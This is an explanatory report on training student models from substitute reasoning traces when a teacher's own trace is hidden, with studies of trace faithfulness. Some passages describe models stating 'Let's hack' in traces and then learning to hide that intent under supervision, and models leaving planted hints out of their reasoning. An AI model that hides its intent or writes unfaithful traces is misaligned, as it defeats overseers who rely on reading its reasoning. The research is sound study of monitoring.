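# Training student models on substitute reasoning traces when the teacher's own reasoning is hidden

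## Reasoning traces, distillation and hidden reasoning

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Many of the strongest models are now reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They try an approach, check intermediate results and start again when something fails. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes it as the intermediate steps in natural language that a model articulates before its final answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input from which it computes the next one, so it can use earlier results in later steps.

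Traces are also good training data. A second model that learns to write similar ones often gets better at the same kinds of problem, which is one reason companies hide them. Anyone training a model on such a system's answers has to replace the missing trace with a summary, an explanation that some model wrote afterwards, or a reconstruction by a third model. This raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the new model becomes more accurate, whether it picks up a habit of justifying answers instead of deriving them, and whether people can still use its written reasoning to oversee it.

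### Training a student on traces

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. There is nothing improper about the technique as such. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

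A developer who owns the teacher can have the student match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outsider usually has only text. The common method in that case is supervised fine-tuning on what the teacher wrote. Each training example consists of a question x, a trace z and an answer y, in that order, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the following sum as small as possible:

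L = − Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, z, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The first sum is over the tokens of the trace, and the second is over the tokens of the answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gives it a probability of 0.01. Over many examples, the student learns to assign high probability to text like that in the training set, so it generates similar text when given a new question.

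The formula is the same whether the teacher wrote the trace z while working towards the answer or another model composed it afterwards. It also doesn't account for whether the trace is true or whether the answer depends on it. The trace usually contributes most of the terms in the sum. With 4,000 tokens of trace and 200 of answer, about 95 percent of the terms concern the trace, so the student mostly practises producing whatever text is used as the trace.

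### The warm start

Distillation is seldom the last step. Developers use reinforcement learning to make a model good at hard problems with checkable answers. The model generates many responses to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. This works only if some responses are correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts, and training can reinforce that success. If its success rate is practically zero, all 64 attempts fail and the model learns nothing from the problem.

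A warm start, also called a cold start, is supervised training on example traces before reinforcement learning begins. It is meant to move the model out of that second situation. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek used distillation to bootstrap the model, applied reinforcement learning, and then had the improved model generate better data for another round of bootstrapping. DeepSeek went through three of these cycles, so in the later ones the teacher was an earlier version of the model itself. Javaheri and colleagues expect that a company distilling a competitor's model would use the competitor's outputs to supplement or replace this bootstrapping data, but they add that nobody outside these companies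 knows what such training pipelines look like.

They also tested whether it makes sense to distill first and then apply reinforcement learning. They trained a range of open models on one set of mathematics questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning, and also trained the smaller models with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone for all but one student, and the combination gave higher accuracy than either alone.

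Their explanation uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 more, while distillation improved pass@k more when k was large. The loss above heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some that fail. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on those that succeed. On this account, a warm start lets a model occasionally solve more problems, and the later training makes it solve them regularly.

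Limited computing power kept the combined runs to students of at most 3 billion parameters, and the accuracy figures come from three mathematics benchmarks, so applying them to the largest models is an extrapolation. Still, it is common to follow distillation with reinforcement learning. This complicates the study of substitute traces, because a trace may work well as a warm start even if some of its lines are wrong, and testing the student right after distillation measures it before its training is complete.

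### What providers show and what they withhold

A teacher's native trace is the full reasoning text it produces before answering. This text is called hidden reasoning when the provider does not show it to users, which is now normal for the main commercial models. Javaheri and colleagues write that the programming interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return the final answer unchanged, along with a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic tells developers in its Claude documentation that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". A setting controls whether they get the summary, and many models omit it by default. Customers pay the same either way, and Anthropic explained in an earlier version of the documentation that it bills for the full trace, not the summary.

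Companies' stated reasons for hiding reasoning have shifted somewhat over time. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It also said it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one without the restraints it puts on answers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping other developers from training on the reasoning. That reading fits what the companies have said since. Anthropic said its summaries keep the benefits of extended reasoning "while preventing misuse", and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes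 the argument that exact traces pass on more capability than summaries do, including in areas such as offensive security, where the same skill serves attackers and defenders.

Hiding traces from users can help the provider monitor its models. OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intentions openly in their traces, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag the misbehaviour. It also found that strong supervision of the trace can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving. A company that publishes raw traces has a motive to train them to look presentable, and hiding them removes that motive. But it also prevents users from monitoring the traces. O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them, because the trace is often the first place where an autonomous process shows signs of going wrong.

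In February 2026 Anthropic publicly alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to improve their own models. It said it could attribute each campaign with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other indicators. On September 30 OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an organised attempt to obtain its models' "protected reasoning", its term for the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI tied a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but cited no technical evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)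 also accused Zhipu, another Chinese company. Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models approach the capabilities of the originals without comparable safeguards. All of these are allegations by companies with a commercial interest in the matter. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations in September as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic's February statement gives the number of exchanges but does not measure what any of the accused models gained from them. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

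### Faithful, monitorable, plausible

People want several different things from a trace, and they easily run them together.

Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what actually determined the model's answer. Researchers mostly test it by changing the prompt or the trace and checking whether the answer and trace change as they should. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect relevant facts about the model's behaviour, here by reading its trace. It is usually measured by how often a monitor gets those facts right. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) treats it as a practical aid for overseeing decisions that are hard to supervise directly, and argues that monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the trace as an argument for the answer.

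An invented case shows how the three come apart. A model has to multiply 17 by 24, and someone has carelessly left the answer key, with the number 408, in the prompt. The model copies the number. Its overseer would like to know whether it used the key. Here are three traces it might have written:

| Trace | Plausible | Faithful | Monitorable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 408." | yes | no | no |
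| "qv k qv 408", which in this model's private shorthand means "copy the key" | no | yes | no |
| "The key gives 408, but I will not use it. 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 86, total 408." | no | no | yes |

The shorthand in the second row records the true cause of the answer, but no reader can understand it. In the third row, the model says something false about the key and then gets every step of the arithmetic wrong. Yet the overseer learns that the model had noticed the key, sees that nothing else in the trace leads to 408, and draws the right conclusion.

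Real traces have each property to some degree. Monitorability depends on the overseer as well as the text, so someone who cracked the shorthand could monitor the second trace. The first row matters most for distillation. Its trace gives a false account of what the model did, but it is an excellent lesson in multiplication, and a student trained on many such traces might well learn to multiply.

### Two gaps

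Between what happens inside a teacher and what a student reads there are two places where information can go missing or change.

The computation-to-trace gap is the difference between the teacher's computation and its native trace. A model computes with large arrays of numbers and outputs the trace as text, one token at a time. Some of what determines the answer may never appear in the trace, as with the answer key in the first row of the table. This gap exists even when the provider publishes the full trace.

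The trace-to-substitute gap is the difference between the teacher's native trace and the text the student receives. It is absent when a developer distils its own model on the full traces. It arises when the native trace is hidden and the student gets a substitute trace, meaning any text that replaces the native trace in training. The substitute may be a summary, which omits steps, or a reconstruction, which may include steps the teacher never took. Javaheri and colleagues say that reconstructed traces need not be faithful to the hidden ones, so long as they are about as useful for bootstrapping a student.

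The two gaps require different evidence. If the teacher is open, anyone can measure the gap between the substitute and the native trace by comparing the two texts. If it is closed, normally only the provider can. Researchers have to experiment on the teacher to measure the computation-to-trace gap, because comparing texts can't reveal a cause that was never written down.

Either gap can occur without the other. Suppose the teacher in the multiplication example wrote that it was copying the key, and a summariser replaced this with the tidy calculation from the first row. The native trace was faithful, and the loss came from the substitution. Suppose instead that the teacher wrote the tidy calculation itself while copying the key, and the student received it word for word. The native trace was then misleading, and the substitution lost nothing. The student trains on the same sentence in both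 cases, so its developers cannot tell from that sentence which happened.

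## How substitute traces are made

The writer of a substitute trace sometimes has the teacher's native trace to work from. When it has only the question and the answer, it has to supply the reasoning from its own knowledge of the subject.

A small invented problem makes the difference easier to follow. A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before? Suppose the teacher's native trace runs like this:

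> Adding the 20 percent back gives 80 × 1.2 = 96. But 20 percent of 96 is 19.20, and 96 − 19.20 = 76.80, not 80. The discount was 20 percent of the original price, so 80 is 80 percent of it, and the original price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. To check, 20 percent of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80.

The teacher then answers that the jacket cost 100 dollars. Its first attempt is a common mistake, and it found the mistake by checking. Here is how five kinds of substitute might read:

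| Substitute | What its writer sees | Text | The mistake with 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's summary | question, native trace, answer | "I tried adding the discount back, found that this did not fit, and worked from the share of the price that remained." | mentioned, without numbers |
| Explanation requested afterwards | question and answer, perhaps the native trace | "A 20 percent discount leaves 80 percent of the price, so the jacket cost 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100." | gone |
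| Answer-conditioned trace | question and answer | "The price must have been 100. Twenty percent of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80, which fits." | gone |
| Reconstructed trace | question and answer, sometimes a summary | "Take off 20 percent: 80 × 0.8 = 64. Wait, the old price can't be lower than the new one. So 0.8 × p = 80, and p = 100." | replaced by a different mistake |
| Altered trace | question, native trace, answer | "It was 100, not 96. 100 − 20 = 80. 96 − 19.20 = 76.80. 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. 80 × 1.2 = 96." | kept, but after the verdict |

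These kinds overlap. A trace is answer-conditioned whenever its writer could see the answer. This includes reconstructed traces, which are long texts that another model writes to replace the missing originals, often with hesitations like those in a native trace.

### The provider's summary

The provider produces a summary from the full native trace and controls its content. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) defines these summaries as non-verbatim abstractions of the internal reasoning, meant to inform users without overloading them or leaking sensitive material. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summaries, and that Claude's hidden reasoning is about five times as long as its summaries. It also describes one summary that dealt only with the formatting of the answer and contained no mathematics.

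Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, examined the reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The median length was 592 tokens, and the median compression was about 4.2 to 1. About 97 percent were in the first person, and most had short sections under bold headings, so they read like someone thinking aloud. But they often name steps without carrying them out, and a student model trained on them practises doing the same. In one of the paper's examples, the summary for a problem about parallel vectors lists the steps (compute two vectors, set them in proportion, solve) but gives none of the results. The rest of that summary is about wanting the explanation to be clear.

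A summary of the teacher's reasoning can still include failed attempts. To make imitation summaries for their experiments, Zhang and colleagues told a model to cover each meaningful step in the reasoning, including a change of approach after a failed attempt, and to skip mechanical arithmetic. Those instructions would produce something like the first row of the table, which shows that the teacher tried one approach and dropped it, but not the number it got or the check that failed. A shorter summary would probably leave out the failed attempt altogether.

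### An explanation requested afterwards

Anyone can ask the teacher how it reached its answer. The reply is new text that the teacher generates from the conversation so far, which may or may not include its earlier trace, depending on the provider. If the trace isn't included, the teacher's account may be no more authoritative than one from another model given the same question and answer.

Even access to the trace would not guarantee an accurate account. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning models do not acknowledge the influence of material in their own traces.

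Explanations also serve a different purpose from traces. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on natural-language explanations as concerned with justification rather than reasoning, and notes that this research generally did not find that requiring explanations after the fact made models more accurate. The explanation in the table is correct and short, and it is probably the best of the five texts for a customer who wants to understand the price. But it leaves out the check that showed the first attempt was wrong, so it gives a student model an example of solving the problem but not of noticing a wrong solution.

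### Answer-conditioned traces

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early method in which a model writes answer-conditioned traces for its own training. Zelikman and colleagues developed it because people had written few worked solutions, not because a teacher's reasoning was hidden. They started with the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of example rationales (their word for reasoning traces). The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the fine-tuned model.

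This loop eventually stalls, because the model gets no training signal from the questions it keeps failing. To fix this, they added a step called rationalization, inspired by a 2019 study in which Rajani and colleagues trained a model on explanations that people had written. For each failed question, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had the model write a new rationale. If the rationale ended in the right answer, they removed the hint from the question and added the example to the training data. The model then trained on the rationale as if it had written it without the hint.

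The ordinary step samples a rationale r from p(r | x), the model's distribution over rationales given the question x. Rationalization samples r from p(r | x, y), where y is the correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the second distribution may be better to search for rationales. The training example is (x, r, y) in both cases, so you can't tell from the data which distribution r came from.

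Rationalization supplied only a small part of the data. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the final model trained on self-generated rationales for 78.2 percent of the training questions, and rationalization added rationales for another 8.5 percent.

The only filter was whether the final answer was right, and this filter is weaker when the model has already seen the answer. In one task, adding two numbers digit by digit, faulty working almost always led to a wrong sum, so the filter removed it. Zelikman and colleagues say this was less true for rationalization, presumably because the model could copy the sum from its prompt even when its working was wrong.

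A clear case of such copying occurred in a variant where the model also saw hints during training. The question was where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then chose the hinted answer, the train station.

The third row of the jacket table shows a less obvious form of the same thing. Its writer already has the answer, 100, so it can start from that number and confirm that it fits. Every statement is true, but a student facing a new discount problem won't have the original price to start from, and the text doesn't show how to find it.

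A method from October 2026 restricts when the writer gets the answer and also controls what it may write about it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, begin with the student's own attempts at questions that come with supporting documents, and have a second model rewrite them. If the student's draft reached the right answer, the rewriting model gets the question, the documents and the draft, and makes the reasoning clearer and better supported. If the draft was wrong, it also gets the correct answer and has to repair the reasoning. The prompt for repairs calls the answer "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbids inventing facts to justify it. Both prompts instruct the model not to "mention a supplied/gold answer, the draft, or the rewriting instructions". (A gold answer is the reference answer in a dataset.)

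That last instruction makes sense because the student won't be given answers when it is in use, so a trace that appeals to one would be a poor example. Li and colleagues also ran a version of STaR for comparison. They used its accepted rationalizations unchanged, and some of these refer to the answer in the hint. Removing such a reference leaves the answer's influence on the rest of the text, but takes away the most obvious sign that would help someone inspecting the data tell a repaired trace from one that a model derived without help.

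The two cases are also less distinct than they seem. For correct drafts, the rewriting model does not receive the answer separately, but the prompt labels the draft as correct, and the draft's reasoning tends to reveal the answer.

The student in the main experiment was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 questions. The selected draft was wrong for 1,625 of them. A repair was acceptable if a frozen copy of the student reached the right answer after reading it with the question and the documents. Repairs for 1,004 questions passed this test, and the other 621 questions went into training with the answer alone. The rewriting model changed about 1 percent of the tokens in correct drafts and about 30 percent in wrong ones. Li and colleagues concede that passing the test does not establish that each step is correct, since the frozen copy also had the question and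 the documents. Their prompts ask for a concise chain, usually of three to seven steps, without unsupported claims. That leaves little room for a mistake and its correction, so the traces the student later trains on leave out most of its own mistakes.

### Reconstructed traces

A reconstruction is supposed to look like the missing original. Zhang and colleagues train a model specially for this and call the method Trace Inversion. It relies on a surrogate, a reasoning model whose traces are available. They collect the surrogate's traces and answers for 10,000 questions and have another model condense each trace into a summary of the kind a commercial provider shows. An inversion model then learns to go the other way, from the summary back to the trace, by minimising

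L = − log p(t | x, b, y)

averaged over the examples, where x is the question, b the summary, y the answer and t the surrogate's full trace. After training, the inversion model receives questions with the real teacher's summaries and answers, and writes a trace for each. A second version of the model works without summaries.

The inversion model is not trained on any of the teacher's traces, unless the teacher is also the surrogate. It learns what a trace usually looks like from the surrogate, and its information about the particular trace it is meant to replace comes from the summary and the answer. The answer can be quite informative because it is often a short worked solution, but a summary may help more. The summary in the jacket table mentions adding the discount back, so the inversion model could probably derive the 96 from it. With only the answer 100, it might produce the same mistake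 because it is common, produce a different one, or include none.

A general-purpose model can write substitute traces without special training. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model the question and the teacher's complete answer, and prompts it to write out the reasoning in the first person, including which approaches the solver considered and why it abandoned one. The model has no record of any abandoned approach, so what it writes about one is invented or correct only by chance. If the trace is shorter than the teacher's answer, the system prompts for an expanded version with omitted derivations, alternatives and checks. Another model then removes announcements of the final answer and any sentence about how the text was written. The finished traces read like a person describing their doubts and choices, and nothing in them indicates that these are made up.

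Wang and colleagues call their traces "auditable", by which they mean organised into stages, self-contained and free of the final answer until the derivation is complete. They add that this is "not a claim that the trace is the target's true hidden computation". They write that a trace with all these properties can still be a post-hoc rationalization, a text that justifies an answer already fixed. They also note that a terse answer from the teacher leaves more of the reasoning to the trace writer's habits, and that the minimum trace length may encourage padding. They tested the complete system on only one mathematics problem, to check that its parts worked together, and report no results on how well student models learn from its output.

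Some reconstructions pair a strong teacher's answers with reasoning in the style of the student's own model family, without trying to resemble the teacher's reasoning. For *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator on 10,000 conversations with a Qwen model, from the same family as the intended student. The generator learned to restore the missing trace from the rest of each conversation, then wrote traces for answers from Anthropic and OpenAI models.

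### How closely reconstructions resemble native traces

DeepSeek-R1 publishes its traces, so Zhang and colleagues could treat it as though its reasoning were hidden and then compare their reconstructions with the originals. The inversion model was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their results for average length and word overlap were these:

| How the text came about | Summary given? | Average tokens | Token-overlap F1 |
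| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1's native traces | – | 6,130.6 | – |
| Prompting only, no training | yes | 978.5 | 35.36 |
| Prompting only, no training | no | 1,040.0 | 37.58 |
| Trained on a weaker surrogate | yes | 4,971.9 | 52.76 |
| Trained on a weaker surrogate | no | 5,434.0 | 49.01 |
| Trained on R1's own traces | yes | 5,767.3 | 64.42 |
| Trained on R1's own traces | no | 6,020.9 | 57.08 |

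F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also occur in the original. Recall, R, is the share of the original's tokens that also occur in the reconstruction. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100.

The realistic case uses the weaker surrogate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its reconstructions reached 81 percent of the originals' length, with an F1 of 52.76. This surrogate was much weaker than the teacher, but as a distilled version of R1 it had already learned to write like the teacher. A teacher with a less familiar style would probably be harder to imitate.

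The score of 52.76 measures shared tokens, not the proportion of the reasoning that the method recovered. Token overlap ignores order, so "it was 100, not 96" and "it was 96, not 100" get a perfect score against each other. Any two solutions to the same problem also share its numbers, its symbols and much ordinary vocabulary. An untrained model prompted with just the question and the answer scored 37.58, with texts about a sixth as long as R1's. Training on the surrogate's traces raised this to 49.01, still without any description of the trace to be reconstructed. Adding the summary raised the score by less than four points. A model can therefore achieve most of the overlap using only the problem, the answer and the general style of such traces. Zhang and colleagues think the overlap figures understate how much summaries improve coherence and the correctness of individual steps, which is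 plausible, but it is also a reason not to rely on the figures.

The same reconstructions scored lower on measures that account for word order, with 29.72 for matching pairs of adjacent words and 24.84 for the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in both texts. The table omits the most useful comparison, which is the overlap between two traces that R1 writes independently for the same problem. Without it, readers can't tell how far 52.76 falls short of what a second trace from R1 would score.

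In one example, R1 has to prove that x² + y² < 1 for positive numbers with x³ + y³ = x − y. R1's native trace tries several approaches and drops them, with remarks such as "Maybe not the best approach". In the passages that Zhang and colleagues print, the reconstruction sets t = y/x and goes more or less directly to the proof. They regard this as an advantage, since dead ends may be noise for a student, and some of their students did better on reconstructions than on R1's own traces. But the reconstruction leaves out most of what R1 wrote.

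An overlap measure can also overstate the similarity between two traces by giving credit for shared words of self-correction when the traces correct different errors. Another problem asks how many terms remain after expanding (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶. Both the native trace and the reconstruction reach the correct answer, 1,028,196, and both discuss an error along the way. In the native trace, R1 corrects the idea that the exponents of y and z must each be even, when only their sum has to be. In the reconstruction, "my initial mistake" refers to counting three terms instead of four in a smaller test case.

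GPT-5.4 mini's traces are hidden, so Zhang and colleagues could only check that their imitation summaries resembled the real summaries in length and style. They write that they cannot tell whether the reconstructed traces match the hidden ones, but that this does not matter in practice because they judge a trace by how much a student gains from training on it.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tested for resemblance differently. They trained one reconstruction model on four open model families, teaching it to prefer native traces to synthetic ones written for the same question and response. They then asked a language-model judge which of two reconstructions was closer to a native trace. One reconstruction was made from the response of the model that wrote the native trace, and the other from a different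 model's response to the same question with the same final answer. Counting ties as half, the judge chose the reconstruction from the same model's response in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. For a fifth family, which the reconstruction model had not trained on, the figure was 61 percent.

A model's visible answer therefore carries some information about how it reasons, perhaps through its strategy, notation or phrasing. The effect is modest, and because the test only shows which of two reconstructions is closer to the original, the closer one may still be far from it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not demonstrate recovery of the model's underlying reasoning.

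For TraceForge, Wang measured how genuine the generated traces looked. A language model judge estimated the probability that each text was a real trace from the Qwen family. Real traces averaged 0.66 and generated ones 0.68. When a second model picked the most convincing of four generated traces, the average rose to 0.82. Since the generated traces scored higher than real ones, the judge was evidently rating how typical a trace looks. Wang notes that the scores measure perceived authenticity, not whether the reasoning is correct.

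### Traces altered to teach badly

Some researchers propose that providers protect a reasoning trace by showing it in a form that people can read but students learn little from, rather than hiding it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set two conditions. A student trained on the altered traces must be less accurate than one trained on the originals by more than a margin δ, and the teacher's accuracy may fall by no more than a small amount ε. In their simplest method, they instruct a second model to rewrite the finished trace so that it teaches badly but keeps its meaning and the correct answer. An optimised version of that instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 percent.

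Antidistillation Sampling, an earlier method, alters the trace while the teacher is writing it. It uses a stand-in student to work out which tokens would make the trace less useful for training, and raises their probability as long as they remain plausible for the teacher. According to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), strong protection of this kind often makes the teacher less accurate and its language less natural. That paper proposes editing the trace only after the teacher has finished, so the answer stays the same. The edits make the presentation more complex to divert the student from the core of the reasoning.

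A trace can be altered without removing information. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) observes that native traces contain a lot of self-talk, which conveys little reasoning but is hard for a student to predict. The method removes the self-talk and, as Ma and colleagues describe it, moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that lead to them. The last row of the jacket table follows this method. It keeps all the numbers from the native trace, including the 96, so a patient reader can work out what happened. But it gives the verdict before the attempt, so a student that imitates it has to state the result before doing the work.

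Other alterations damage the reasoning itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where a protected model still gives the correct answer but its intermediate reasoning gets worse. The trace then misleads users as well as student models.

These methods apply to providers that show their traces, which the main commercial providers do not. However, outsiders cannot easily tell a summary from an altered trace. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether providers design their summaries to be poor training material.

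## Whether a teacher's own trace shows its computation

Even when a provider publishes a teacher's own traces in full, they may not show the reasoning that produced the teacher's answers, so a student trained on them may not receive that reasoning. Researchers cannot yet read a model's internal calculations well enough to check a trace against them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness and that all existing measures are proxies.

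### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two prompts differ only in the biasing feature, and the answers differ while neither trace mentions it, then the question must affect the answer at least partly by some route other than what the trace says.

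Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young later repeated it on other models, with this procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

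The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen a particular option before, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not just being brief. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

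Suppose a model answers 400 questions with and without a hint, and on 100 of them it switches to the hinted option. If 40 of those 100 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 40 percent. The other 60 omit something that probably changed the answer, though models don't always answer the same way twice. If 8 of those 60 answers would have switched anyway, excluding them raises the rate to 40 out of 92, or 43 percent. Sampling error is about ten points either way.

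The 40 percent covers only cases where a planted hint worked, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary traces are faithful. Even the 40 traces that mention the hint can misdescribe how the model chose its answer. The other 60 may still contain many true statements about the subject.

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Two methods of judging the traces gave these disclosure rates, in percent:

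| Model | Keyword rules, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
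| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, against 39 percent in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment account for the difference. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. The keyword rules accepted any matching mention, while Claude had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3 percent by the rules and panel and 53.9 percent by Claude. In a companion paper, Young (2026) concludes that a disclosure rate is not an objective property of a model. Comparisons between models are safer when the same judge reads all the traces, but the order can still change with the judge, as it does for Qwen3.5-27B, which ranks first by one method and seventh by the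 other.

Since Young's hints always pointed to wrong options, a developer who kept only correct answers for training would discard the traces that followed them. Hints that lead to right answers are a bigger problem because the developer would keep those traces. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, the traces that pass a correctness filter are also the most likely to omit outside help.

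### Cutting the trace short and inserting errors

A hint test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Two other tests measure whether the written steps affect the answer at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran both on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023).

The truncation test used 100 traces per question. Each trace was cut after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and the model was asked for its answer at each cut. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the remaining four did not change the answer and may be a post-hoc rationalization.

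The inserted-error test replaced one sentence of the trace with a version containing a mistake and had the model continue from there. One question said that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent. With the 24 changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2.

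They summarised each test as an area over a curve. If s(f) is the share of cases in which the model still gives its original answer when the cut or error comes at fraction f of the trace, the area is

A = ∫₀¹ (1 − s(f)) df

A is 0 if the intervention never changes the answer, and rises the more the answer depends on the written steps. Five of their eight tasks show the range:

| Task | A, truncation | A, inserted error | Accuracy without trace, % | Accuracy with trace, % |
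| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's written reasoning almost never affected its answers on the easy science questions, but it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems. On LogiQA, the answers depended heavily on the written steps, yet accuracy rose by only about one point.

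Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and with paraphrases, which worked about as well as the originals. So the benefit came from the meaning of the sentences, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. Larger models' traces were less faithful on most of the tasks. However, the traces averaged only four sentences and came from a model that had not been trained to reason at length, as current teachers are.

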